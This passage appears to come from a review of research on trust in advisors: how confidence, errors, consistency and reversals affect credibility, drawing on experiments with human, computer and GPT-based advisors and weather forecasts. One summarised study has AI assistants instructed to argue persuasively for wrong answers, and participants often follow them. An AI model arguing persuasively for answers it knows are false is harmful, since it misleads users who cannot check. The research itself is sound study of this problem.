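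The confident advisor may have suffered more than the competent one because people hold advisors responsible for the confidence they choose to express. If the error had only made people think the advisor's answers were less reliable, both advisors might have suffered equally. But the difference is also consistent with the calibration account, because one bad answer may be stronger evidence about whether someone exaggerates than about whether they are competent.

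The idea of commitment also helps explain why some overconfident people escape punishment. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) compared confidence expressed in words with confidence expressed through manner. Meikle said in Mendoza College of Business' *Research* (2018) that overconfident candidates who had shown confidence nonverbally remained the most trusted, even after participants learned that it was excessive. Pozzi and Mazzarella point out that gestures and posture are vaguer than words and so commit a speaker to less. An assistant that communicates in text leaves a record of what it claimed, which should make it easier to hold to account if the user discovers the error.

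Public bodies face a similar problem when they must give advice before the evidence is complete. A health agency that presents a provisional finding as settled may persuade more people at first, but it then has to revise a firm claim if the finding proves wrong. If people judge agencies as they judge witnesses, admitting uncertainty in advance would reduce an agency's influence at first but protect trust later. Pozzi and Mazzarella's unconfident witness began 0.59 points behind the confident one and finished 1.43 points ahead once both proved wrong. That witness had expressed doubt only about the passenger and was sure about the accident and the weather. An agency might likewise do best to say which part of its advice could change, without hedging everything. Unlike a witness, an agency may also announce the correction itself, and people may give it some credit for doing so.

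### When the advisor's record is visible, hidden or for sale

*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested the calibration hypothesis with advice that participants could use to win money, whereas readers of a trial transcript don't have to act on the testimony. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They spread their confidence over 14 ranges, each ten pounds wide, then saw an advisor recommend one range and could revise their answer. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning $100. The experimenters truthfully told participants that the strangers weighed between 90 and 230 pounds, and also said that the advisors had seen full-body pictures.

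Each participant had one of four fictional advisors. Confident advisors claimed to be 95% sure on average and modest ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, accurate advisors always chose the right range and inaccurate ones were always off by two to four ranges. Participants saw the correct weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every advisor gave correct advice without stating any confidence, and participants received no feedback. These last five showed how much influence the advisors had retained.

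Participants rated their advisors on a five-point scale covering qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and reliability. Confident advisors scored 4.00 when accurate and 2.23 when inaccurate. Modest advisors scored 3.67 when accurate and 2.84 when inaccurate. Inaccuracy therefore lowered ratings by 1.77 points for confident advisors and 0.83 for modest ones, as the calibration hypothesis predicts.

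The average weight of advice was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and whether they had been confident made no significant difference. Misplaced confidence damaged an advisor's reputation but did not significantly reduce the advisor's influence beyond the effect of being inaccurate.

A weight of 0.54 is high for an advisor who had been wrong five times out of five. Participants may have kept listening because the advisors had seen better pictures. The formula could also have exaggerated the influence of discredited advisors. Sah and colleagues measured the size of each revision but not its direction, so anyone who moved away from the advice would also count as persuaded.

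The second study, with 377 participants, varied whether people could learn how accurate the advisor was. One group received free feedback after each of five photographs, another received none, and a third could buy it in advance for one lottery ticket per photograph. That was expensive, because a perfect answer earned only two tickets.

| Feedback on the advisor | Weight given to confident and modest advisors | Weight given to accurate and inaccurate advisors |
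|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 and 0.63 (not significant) | 0.82 and 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 and 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.79 (not significant) |
| For sale | 0.77 and 0.54 | No significant difference |

With free feedback, participants responded to accuracy and again rated advisors who were confident and wrong as the least credible. Without feedback, accuracy affected neither influence nor credibility, and confident advisors had more influence and higher credibility ratings (3.54 against 3.20).

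People were still somewhat cautious in their ratings. They rated a confident advisor 4.41 when they could see the advisor's accuracy and 3.54 when they couldn't, but they followed the advice about as closely in both cases.

When feedback was for sale, 44% of participants bought it at least once. Participants with a modest advisor bought it 1.58 times on average, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident advisor. The advisor's actual accuracy had no effect on how often they bought it. Someone who believes a claim of 95% confidence will expect feedback to confirm it nearly every time, so paying for it seems wasteful. But feedback is needed to check that claim, and by the earlier calculation, an error from a confident advisor would be very informative.

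Participants who never bought feedback gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and modest ones 0.42. Those who did buy it gave them almost identical weights, 0.67 and 0.68. Since participants chose whether to buy feedback, this doesn't prove that feedback made them rely less on confidence. Those who bought it may have been more sceptical to begin with.

Price and Stone's students seemed to prefer an overconfident advisor even though they could see how the stocks performed. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons for the discrepancy. The students had no money at stake and no estimates of their own to improve. Both advisors also predicted the same direction for every stock, so the overconfident one never made an error that the other avoided. And the overconfident advisor's estimates were only about 15 percentage points more extreme, which may be too little to notice, compared with a gap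 of about 65 points in the photograph studies.

### Correcting for an advisor's overconfidence

Advisors who are always right or always wrong are easy to classify, so their stated confidence adds nothing useful. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, suggest this is one reason miscalibration did not affect the weight people gave advice in the photograph task. Real advisors are right some of the time, so the advisee has to work out what "90% sure" means when a particular person says it.

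Stanciu and Fiser illustrate this with two students who each scored 70% on a maths test. Anna had expected 100% and Emma 60%. Anna now says she is 90% sure she can solve an equation, and Emma says 70%. Subtracting Anna's excess of 30 points gives 60%, and adding Emma's shortfall of 10 gives 80%, so Emma is the better person to ask.

To see whether people make such corrections, they had 60 participants watch two fictional advisors judge which of two pictures contained an alien. Each advisor marked an answer and a confidence level on a slider, and participants then saw where the alien was. After 120 trials, with regular summaries of each advisor's accuracy and average confidence, participants placed 60 bets of their own without seeing the pictures. They saw only the advisors' answers, which always conflicted, and how confident each advisor was.

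Half the participants saw one well-calibrated advisor and another who was equally accurate but overconfident by about 15 points. They should have preferred the overconfident advisor only when that advisor was more than 15 points surer than the other. On average, they chose whoever was surer, although individuals varied widely. The other participants saw a well-calibrated advisor and an underconfident one. They should have adjusted the underconfident advisor's confidence upward, but they didn't, and even slightly favored the well-calibrated advisor.

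Participants had paid attention. In a separate block of trials, two advisors were equally confident but one was more accurate, and people favoured the more accurate one by about 13 points of confidence, close to the ideal 15. They could learn that one advisor was better, but didn't learn to discount one advisor's "90% sure". In the worked example, they would have ended up nearer 86% sure of B than 55%.

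They also based their own confidence almost entirely on the advisor they had chosen, ignoring the one who disagreed. Suppose one advisor says B with 90% confidence and an equally well-calibrated one says A with 80%. If their evidence is independent and the listener has no other information, the odds on B are 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the listener should be 69% sure of B. Someone who ignores the second advisor will be 90% sure, and may repeat the answer to others with that much confidence.

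This was a small experiment, and a 15-point bias may be hard to see on a slider without numbers. The advisors also had no reason to exaggerate, and people might try harder to correct for the confidence of someone trying to sell them something. Still, the task was unusually favourable for learning, with feedback on every trial and a constant bias. People who see an advisor's errors only occasionally are unlikely to do better.

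### Assistants that are always wrong

An AI assistant can argue for its answer, which Sah and colleagues' fictional advisors could not do. Arguing might expose a bad advisor, because false claims are harder to defend, or help it avoid detection. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments using older OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

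Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each discussion. The experimenters told the advisor which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the main measure was how often participants switched to the advisor's answer.

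In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second received no feedback. In both, the last question was one participants felt unsure about. The third experiment assigned 420 students at random to receive feedback or not, and the last question was the one they had answered correctly and with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk them into an error. The fourth recruited adults online, gave everyone feedback and compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI assistant's answer in the final conversation.

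| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participants unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participants confident and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: participants confident and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participants confident, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

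With feedback, participants relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, even though it had just argued for four wrong answers in a row. The third experiment matters most because it randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

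The pattern closely resembles that of Sah and colleagues' second study, in which accurate and inaccurate advisors had weights of 0.82 and 0.53 with free feedback, but 0.77 and 0.79 without it. The sizes aren't directly comparable because one study measured how far estimates moved and the other measured how often people switched answers. Jones and colleagues instructed the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and did not vary its confidence separately, so their experiments can't show whether a hesitant assistant would have lost less trust when it was wrong.

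Even with feedback, 61% of unsure participants accepted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong all four times. Chance explains some of this, since the experimenters estimated that people this unsure of their first answer would switch about 40% of the time anyway. As in the photograph studies, participants used the advice despite their low opinion of the advisor. They rated their likelihood of following the assistant's advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7. They were also unsure whether it had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them, and rated the two explanations almost equally.

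Participants without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them during the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those who had resisted false answers did not become more wary of the assistant in the final conversation. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the witness experiments, by contrast, an authoritative source had told participants that the witness was wrong, and a single error damaged the credibility of a confident witness's whole statement.

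Feedback, rather than conversation, seemed to make people sensitive to the assistant's record. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a line stating which answer the assistant considered correct. With feedback, they accepted this hint 25% of the time from an assistant that had always been right and 6% of the time from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Being able to question the assistant made its advice more persuasive overall, but did not enable people to judge its reliability without feedback.

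Trust in the assistants also started high. In the fourth experiment, people who disagreed with GPT-5 in their first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. That rate rose to 90% when GPT-5 went on to be right every time, which was not a significant increase, and fell to 55% when it was right half the time. The odds calculation predicts something similar, because an advisee who already expects an advisor to be right learns little from a correct answer. For human advisors, the rate was 51% after a good record and 45% after a mixed one, which was not a significant difference. Many of them had to defend answers they did not understand, so their explanations may have undone the benefit of being right.

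### Why everyday use provides little feedback

Jones and colleagues suggest that ordinary use of assistants is often closer to their no-feedback condition. People tend to ask about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to spot errors. Feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may take months to arrive and can be hard to interpret. Someone who follows an assistant's advice on a job application and gets no interview may not be able to tell whether the cause was the advice, the job market or their own qualifications. Questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend may never get a definite answer.

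Users can often check an answer against another source, so they are more like the participants who had to pay for feedback. Checking takes time and effort, and a confident answer makes it seem less worthwhile. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues' participants looked things up more often after the AI had hedged. An assistant that sounds sure of everything may therefore discourage the checks that would show when its confidence is misplaced. Without feedback, people can also judge an advisor by whether it agrees with them, but this can lead them to favor an advisor that shares their mistakes. Jones and colleagues ruled out this way of judging by having every assistant, accurate or not, agree with participants in exactly half of the first four conversations.

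Some uses provide quick feedback. A programmer who runs an assistant's code may see within seconds that it fails, and a cook soon discovers that a recipe has too much salt. The experiments offered either authoritative feedback or none, so they can't show how well people learn from partial and unreliable evidence. They also paid participants nothing for accuracy and lasted a single session, whereas someone who has used an assistant for a year may have seen enough errors to know roughly where it is weak.

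It is difficult to judge an assistant's accuracy when it is usually right. In 20 checked answers, an assistant that is 95% accurate would make one error on average and one that is 85% accurate would make three, a difference that luck could easily hide. People without feedback continued to rely even on an assistant that was wrong every time, which should be the easiest kind to detect.

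## What a change of answer tells people about an advisor's skill and honesty

Advisees who get no feedback can still notice when an advisor gives two answers that can't both be right. If a pharmacist says on Monday that two medicines are safe to take together and on Tuesday that they aren't, one of those answers was wrong, even if the customer never learns which. A reversal gives advisees some of the information that feedback would. It may also be a clue to the advisor's motives, since someone who earns money by recommending a product has little reason to stop.

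### Why consistency can signal skill

Suppose a question has two possible answers. Skilled advisors judge it correctly 90% of the time, unskilled ones 60% of the time, and half of all advisors are skilled. Each advisor looks at the question twice, and the two judgments are independent.

A skilled advisor's answers match if both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which happens 82% of the time. An unskilled advisor's answers match 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). An advisee who knows these figures can work out how likely the advisor is to be skilled:

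chance of skill after matching answers = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.52) = 61%

chance of skill after a reversal = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 27%

The same figures show how far the advisee should trust the latest answer and the advisor's next one.

| What the advisee has heard | Chance that the advisor is skilled | Chance that the latest answer is right | Expected accuracy on the next question |
|---|---|---|---|
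| One answer | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Two matching answers | 61% | 87% | 78% |
| A reversal | 27% | 50% | 68% |

A reversal lowers the chance that an advisor is skilled by 23 percentage points, while matching answers raise it by only 11, because even unskilled advisors usually give matching answers. Learning that a single answer was wrong would lower the chance to 20%, so in this example a reversal lowers it nearly as much as a proven error would.

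These figures depend on the two judgments being independent. An advisor who remembers the first answer and repeats it has made only one judgment, so the match is no evidence of skill. The example also assumes that both judgments are equally well informed. Even a skilled advisor who has learned more in the meantime will often have reason to change their answer.

### Advisors who repeat themselves to look skilled

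If people take consistency as a sign of skill, advisors have a reason to fake it. In *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), Falk and Zimmermann modelled this problem and tested it in an experiment, which they later published in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017).

In their model, a person chooses between red and blue twice in public. Skilled people know which is right. Unskilled people receive an imperfect clue before each choice, and the later clue is at least as reliable as the earlier one. Everyone gains 1 for a right choice, but also cares about appearing skilled. An unskilled person whose clues conflict will repeat the first choice if:

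share of skilled people × value of appearing skilled ≥ chance that the new choice is right − chance that the old choice is right

Suppose the first clue favours red and is right 60% of the time, and the second favours blue and is right 70% of the time. Blue is then 61% likely to be right and red 39%, so repeating "red" is 22 percentage points less likely to be right than switching to blue. If half of all people are skilled, an unskilled person will still repeat "red" whenever appearing skilled is worth at least 43% as much as being right. Once every unskilled person does this, everyone is consistent, so consistency no longer shows who is skilled.

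In the experiment, 64 students acted as agents and estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts. They had a minute to look at each text and earned more for accurate estimates. Both texts contained 233 e's, and everyone knew that the two counts were the same. Another 32 students, the principals, each chose one of two agents for a third estimate and earned up to €10 depending on its accuracy. The principals knew only how far apart each agent's two estimates were. The chosen agent received €10. The agents knew all these rules from the start.

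Three quarters of the principals chose the more consistent agent. Agents whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with 22% for those whose estimates differed by more than 31.

The agents had evidently expected this. Their two estimates differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 for 72 students who did the same task without principals. Larger differences went with larger errors among those students (a correlation of 0.43), but there was no significant relationship among the agents, who hoped to be chosen. The principals' interest in consistency had made it useless as a sign of accuracy, yet they still relied on it.

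Even if no one fakes consistency, inconsistency is better evidence about accuracy than consistency is in this task. If two estimates of the same number are 50 apart, their errors must add up to at least 50, but two identical estimates could both be wrong by 100. Part of the 0.43 correlation was therefore built into the measure, because Falk and Zimmermann compared the gap between two estimates with the errors in those same estimates.

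Another of their experiments showed that the wish to be consistent can make people neglect useful information. Students estimated the number of peas in a bowl, and the experimenter then told them the average estimate of an earlier group, which was fairly accurate. Those who had already given the experimenter an estimate ended up further from that average, and earned less, than those who had only looked at the bowl. Reputation may not be the whole explanation, since people also favor a number because they think of it as their own. Either way, an advisor who has committed to an answer may stick to it after seeing good evidence against it.

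### Why consistency can also signal bias

A financial advisor who recommends the same fund whatever the markets do may have good reason to believe in it, or may be earning a commission. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) modelled advisees who are unsure of both the advisor's knowledge and motives.

In the advisor-guesser game, a hidden pot is equally likely to be blue or red. The blue pot contains three blue balls and two red ones, and the red pot contains three red and two blue. In each round the advisor draws three balls, returning each to the pot, and recommends a colour. The guesser then guesses the pot's colour. The pot stays the same throughout, so an advisor who keeps count usually becomes better informed. Many earlier models of reputation used a new question in every round, so a changed recommendation didn't contradict the previous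 one.

Unbiased advisors earn money when the guesser is right. Blue-biased advisors earn money whenever the guesser chooses blue, and red-biased advisors whenever the guesser chooses red. The guesser knows how common each type is, but not which type is giving the advice.

Each additional ball of one colour multiplies the odds on a pot of that colour by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Suppose an unbiased advisor draws two red balls and one blue in the first round and recommends red. If the next three balls are all blue, the advisor has seen two more blue balls than red. The odds on a blue pot are now 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%, so the advisor switches to blue.

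A biased advisor has no reason to switch, so in theory the guesser learns from a switch that the advisor is honest, but also that the evidence is weak. An advisor who has just switched can be at most three balls ahead on the new colour, so that colour is at most 77% likely. When an advisor keeps recommending the same colour, the evidence for it may be strong, but the chance that the advisor is biased also rises.

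Kamijo and colleagues looked for an equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would gain by abandoning. When guessers have no other information, unbiased advisors in this equilibrium report whichever colour their evidence favours, and biased advisors always recommend their own colour. Even an advisor who is probably biased is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the model predicts that guessers will follow every recommendation, whether it is a reversal or a repetition.

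This changes if guessers can also draw balls. A guesser who has seen four more red balls than blue has stronger evidence than an advisor who has just switched to blue, and should ignore the recommendation. A guesser with enough contrary evidence should also ignore an advisor who has never switched, since that advisor may be biased. When guessers draw one ball in each of ten rounds, such cases can arise if there is any chance that the advisor is biased.

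### How people responded in the game

Kamijo and colleagues recruited 262 participants, mostly young adults, from a student pool at Waseda University in Tokyo to play online for 10 or 20 rounds. The advisor had a 50%, 80% or 100% chance of being unbiased, depending on the group, and the experimenters told participants the chance. Correct guesses increased a guesser's chance of winning 500 yen. Nobody learned the colour of the pot until the end. Some guessers also drew one ball of their own per round, and some received advice from a computer.

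Guessers who drew no balls and had a human advisor who might be biased followed about 75% of the recommendations, instead of the predicted 100%. Both reversals and repetitions made them less likely to follow a recommendation. The table gives the estimated change in the log-odds of following a recommendation, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means guessers were less likely to follow it.

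| Advisor | Number of guessers | Effect of a reversal | Effect of each further repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, possibly biased | 42 | −0.85 (0.39) | −0.25 (0.09) |
| Human, known to be unbiased | 19 | −0.93 (0.45) | +0.19 (0.10) |
| Human, possibly biased; guesser also draws a ball | 41 | −0.29 (0.36) | −0.22 (0.10) |
| Computer, possibly biased | 40 | −0.75 (0.31) | −0.07 (0.04) |
| Computer, known to be unbiased | 18 | −0.54 (0.57) | +0.25 (0.14) |

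An effect of −0.85 multiplies the odds of following a recommendation by 0.43. A guesser who would otherwise follow it 75% of the time would do so about 56% of the time after a reversal. One further repetition would lower the 75% to 70%.

A reversal also ends a run of repetitions, so its net effect on persuasiveness depends on how many times in a row the advisor has given the same advice. According to these estimates, a possibly biased advisor who has recommended red four times in a row would be about as persuasive switching to blue as recommending red again. After a single "red", switching would be considerably less persuasive than repeating it.

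When guessers knew that a human advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer reduced compliance, but reversals still did. This supports the idea that long repetition makes people suspect bias, while a reversal makes them doubt the advisor's knowledge.

After the game, guessers whose advisor might have been biased estimated the probability that the advisor was unbiased. Their estimates were about 1.5 percentage points higher for each reversal during the game. This effect is small, but it runs opposite to the effect on compliance, so people could think an advisor more honest for changing and still be less willing to act on the new recommendation.

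Guessers who drew their own balls relied mainly on those draws. Their odds of following a recommendation were about six times higher when it matched the colour they had drawn more often, and a reversal had no significant effect. The extra information did not make their guesses less accurate, although that was possible under the model. It seems to have helped them reject wrong recommendations.

### Were guessers right to be wary?

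Kamijo and colleagues treat the 25% shortfall in compliance as a departure from rational behaviour. But their model assumes that unbiased advisors keep count of every ball, and most of the unbiased human advisors didn't. In 89.5% of cases, they recommended the majority colour among the latest three balls.

This makes a reversal much less informative. If an advisor says "red" and then "blue", each time based on three new balls, the two recommendations cancel out and the pot is equally likely to be either colour. After "red, red, blue", the pot is still 65% likely to be red, so the guesser should still guess red. Guessers couldn't see the balls, but may have noticed that their advisors changed their advice too readily. Unbiased humans reversed 3.66 times in ten rounds on average, compared with 2.61 times for unbiased computers that did keep count.

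Kamijo and colleagues argue that the advisors' habits cannot justify the penalty for repetition, because a run of identical recommendations is still weak evidence for the recommended colour. This is true, but the evidence can be very weak. Suppose half of advisors are unbiased and go by the latest three balls, while the other half are biased and never change their recommendation. An unbiased advisor would give ten identical recommendations only about 1.3% of the time, so an advisor who does so is almost certainly biased. The recommended colour is then 50.6% likely to be right, and a guesser who ignores it is hardly worse off.

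Real biased advisors reversed 2.88 times on average, although the model predicts they never will. The difference from unbiased advisors was not statistically significant, so reversals were weaker evidence of honesty than the theory implies.

### Did people forgive computers for changing?

Kamijo and colleagues conclude that resistance to reversals and repetitions effectively disappears when the advisor is a computer. Their results support this better for repetition than for reversals. When the advisor might be biased, each further repetition reduced the log-odds by 0.25 for human advisors and 0.07 for computers. The effect of a reversal was similar for both, at −0.85 for humans and −0.75 for computers, and both effects were statistically significant.

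The claim that the reversal penalty disappears is based on the group whose computer was known to be unbiased. That group had only 18 guessers, and its estimated effect was −0.54, with a standard error of 0.57. This estimate is not significant, but the true effect could plausibly lie between about −1.7 and +0.6. That range includes both no penalty and a penalty larger than the one for human advisors, so the result doesn't show that people forgave the computer.

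Guessers also had a reason to doubt a computer that changed its recommendation. The experimenters had programmed it to recommend the wrong colour in 10% of rounds, and told guessers so. In ten rounds, these mistakes alone would cause about 1.6 reversals, more than half of the unbiased computers' average. A change after a long run was often a mistake that the computer would undo in the next round. Guessers may therefore have penalised computers for reversals because of this known error rate rather than any general attitude to machines.

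Overall, people followed advice from computers about 6 percentage points more often than advice from humans, a borderline significant difference. Most of this came from biased advisors, whose advice people followed 15 points more often when the advisor was a computer. For unbiased advisors, the difference was 3 points and not significant. Since people mainly followed biased advice more often, the overall increase is hardly a sign that communication improved.

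Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people trust computers more because they don't suspect them of hidden motives. But after allowing for the number of reversals, guessers rated computers about 5.6 points less likely than humans to be unbiased. These comparisons are imperfect because games with possibly biased computers lasted 20 rounds and those with possibly biased humans only 10. Guessers also knew the computer's exact rules, unlike users of AI assistants.

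### Forecasts that change from one day to the next

Weather forecasters regularly have to choose between consistency and accuracy. A forecast made the day before a storm is usually more accurate than one made two days before, but some forecasters hesitate to revise their forecasts for fear of losing the public's trust. Burgeno and Joslyn, in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (2020), compared how much trust is lost when a forecast changes and when it is wrong.

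In three experiments, a total of 683 students saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall. They then advised a school whether to close, and were supposed to recommend closing if they expected at least six inches. They lost two points for recommending closure and six for recommending that the school stay open in heavy snow, and they could exchange leftover points for money. After learning how much snow had fallen, they rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

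| Tuesday's forecast | Trust in experiment 1 | Trust in experiment 2 | Trust in experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and the same as Monday's | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Right, but different from Monday's | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Wrong, and the same as Monday's | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Wrong, and different from Monday's | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Participants trusted forecasters less when they changed a forecast or got it wrong, but errors reduced trust more. In standardized units (Cohen's *d*), the effect of an error was 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79 in the three experiments, and the effect of a change was 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61. In the first two experiments, participants trusted forecasters who changed to the right forecast more than those who stuck to a wrong one. In the third, this difference was not statistically significant.

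The third experiment compared changes and errors most fairly, because all of them were two inches and crossed the six-inch threshold for closing the school. In the other two experiments, every error crossed the threshold but only half of the changes did. The penalty for inconsistency was largest when every change affected the decision, as a change from yes to no always does.

In the third experiment, forecasters who changed from a correct prediction on Monday to an incorrect one on Tuesday received the lowest trust ratings. But their average of 2.89 was only 0.22 below that of forecasters who were wrong on both days. Participants seem to have judged the forecasts mainly by the latest prediction, giving little credit for having been right earlier.

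Part of the apparent effect of changing an answer is an effect of being wrong. A forecaster who changes to the right answer must have been wrong the day before, unlike one who gave the right answer on both days. Ratings that participants gave before they knew the outcome avoid some of this problem, and inconsistency had smaller effects on them (0.17, 0.24 and 0.39). Burgeno and Joslyn had expected larger effects on these ratings, since consistency should matter more as a sign of skill when people have no evidence of accuracy.

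Participants also relied heavily on the newer forecast. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their estimates by 0.83 inches, compared with 0.11 inches for an extra inch in Monday's, and the other experiments gave similar results. Participants treated a change as a sign of uncertainty. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they advised closing 23% of the time if it had changed since Monday and 9% if it hadn't.

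Trust in a forecaster also did not generally decline over a series of inconsistent forecasts, even though each fictional forecaster was either always consistent or always inconsistent. Participants may have attributed the inconsistency to that week's weather rather than to the forecaster. If so, a change can make people less sure of a forecast without lowering their opinion of the forecaster.

A later experiment by Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, used 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a real snowstorm, with changes of up to eight inches between forecasts. Among 398 students, each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%, but each inch of change between forecasts reduced those odds by about 7%, so inconsistency slightly increased trust.

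This may be partly because of the storm they used. Most of the changes were upward, and in 72% of those cases more snow fell than the latest forecast predicted, so the forecaster had at least moved in the right direction. Only 31% of the changes crossed the six-inch threshold. Burgeno and Joslyn also suggest that a change alerts people to uncertainty, which makes the forecast seem less wrong if it misses. This resembles the earlier finding that people don't mind uncertain advice about uncertain events. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that changing a forecast need not reduce trust.

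People are even more tolerant of inconsistency when it is between different forecasters. In an experiment in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2021), 349 students saw two forecasts at once from different providers. Disagreement between the forecasts did not significantly reduce trust overall, while inaccuracy lowered it from 3.51 to 2.40. Forecasters who disagree with each other haven't contradicted themselves, so neither has obviously made a mistake that reflects on their skill.

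A variation on the worked example shows why changing a forecast should do so little harm to a forecaster's reputation for skill. Suppose skilled forecasters are right 60% of the time on Monday and 90% on Tuesday, because they use the new data well, while unskilled ones are right 60% of the time on both days. Skilled forecasters will change their answer 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) and unskilled ones 48% of the time. If half are skilled, the chance that a forecaster who changes is skilled falls only from 50% to 47%, compared with 27% when both forecasts were equally accurate. The new forecast is also 67% likely to be right, so people should follow it.

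The guessers in the ball-and-pot game had less reason to welcome a change. Their advisors should also have become better informed over time, but the human ones mostly ignored what they had already seen, so a new recommendation was often no better than the old one. People may have learned from experience that later forecasts are better than earlier ones. With an unfamiliar advisor, they have to judge whether the new answer is better than the first, which depends on why the advisor changed it.

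## Why the advisor changed: new evidence, self-correction or pressure

An advisor may change an answer because of new evidence, because it found a mistake on a second look, or because somebody objected. Correcting its own error without being pressed is self-correction rather than giving in to pressure. The advisee may see no difference, since in each case a new answer replaces the old one. But the new answer deserves more trust if the advisor would rarely have dropped a correct answer in the same circumstances.

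### Which answer to believe

Suppose 80% of an advisor's challenged answers are right, and under pressure the advisor abandons 15% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 challenged answers, the advisor abandons 12 of the 80 right ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, keeping 68 right answers and 10 wrong ones.

chance that the first answer was right, after a reversal = 12 / (12 + 10) = 55%

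chance that the first answer was right, after the advisor holds firm = 68 / (68 + 10) = 87%

The reversal should make the advisee much less sure of the first answer, but it isn't a good enough reason to adopt the new one. If the question has only two possible answers, the new one is 45% likely to be right. Before the challenge, the odds were 4 to 1 that the first answer was right. This advisor is about 3.3 times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, and that ratio would have to be above 4 for the new answer to be the better bet.

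If the advisor gives in to pressure equally often when its first answer is right and when it is wrong, that answer is still 80% likely to be right, whether the advisor drops it or defends it. Giving in is therefore no evidence that the first answer was wrong. The table compares this case with others, using illustrative rates and a question with two possible answers.

| Why the advisor reconsiders | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Chance the first answer was right, after a reversal | Chance the first answer was right, after no change | Final answers that are right |
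|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | 5% | 80% | 20% | 95% | 92% |
| Unprompted recheck | 2% | 40% | 17% | 87% | 86% |
| Pushback, which sways the advisor somewhat | 15% | 50% | 55% | 87% | 78% |
| Pushback, to which the advisor gives way regardless | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The advisee should usually accept a change that follows new evidence or an unprompted recheck. In both pushback cases, the advisee should keep the first answer, though with much less confidence in one case than in the other. Someone who always accepts the last advisor's latest answer does no better than a coin toss, even though that advisor's first answers are right 80% of the time.

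An advisor who reverses under pressure may still be worth consulting. The advisor's first answers are just as good, and the advisee only has to stop treating responses to pressure as evidence. What a reversal suggests about the advisor's skill is a separate question.

The starting figure of 80% has to describe the answers that people challenge, not all the advisor's answers. If people mostly challenge wrong answers, the figure should be lower, and the new answer becomes more attractive.

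### Founders who conceded a point

Bystanders to an exchange sometimes see the evidence that prompted the advisor to change position. When they do, they don't need the advisor's reaction to work out which answer is right, but they may still use it to judge the advisor. In *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one’s stance in spite of the evidence*, John, Jeong and colleagues (2019) examined how people judge someone who "backs down" after hearing facts that contradict a public position.

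The first study used a real competition in which 84 startup founders, selected from 368 applicants, pitched to a panel of investors. Each founder then answered questions for two minutes, during which investors sometimes presented facts that contradicted the pitch. Coders read the transcripts and judged that 20 founders had backed down. When an investor pointed out that one founder's insole design was really for making shoes, the founder conceded that insoles might not be the right business.

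Of the 84 founders, 22 reached the final, and the odds of reaching it were 5.87 times as high for those who had backed down. The paper describes them as 5.87 times more likely to advance, but that overstates the difference. Given the totals, the odds ratio fits only one split, in which 11 of the 20 founders who backed down advanced (55%), compared with 11 of the other 64 (17%). Those who backed down were about 3.2 times as likely to advance.

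This correlation doesn't show that backing down helped. Founders who could admit a weakness may also have had better businesses or prepared more thoroughly. Investors didn't always contradict founders, so the 64 who "did not back down" may include some who were never contradicted. The investors were also judging founders who had just agreed with them, and people who demand a change may see it differently from those who only watch.

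### Seeming intelligent and seeming confident

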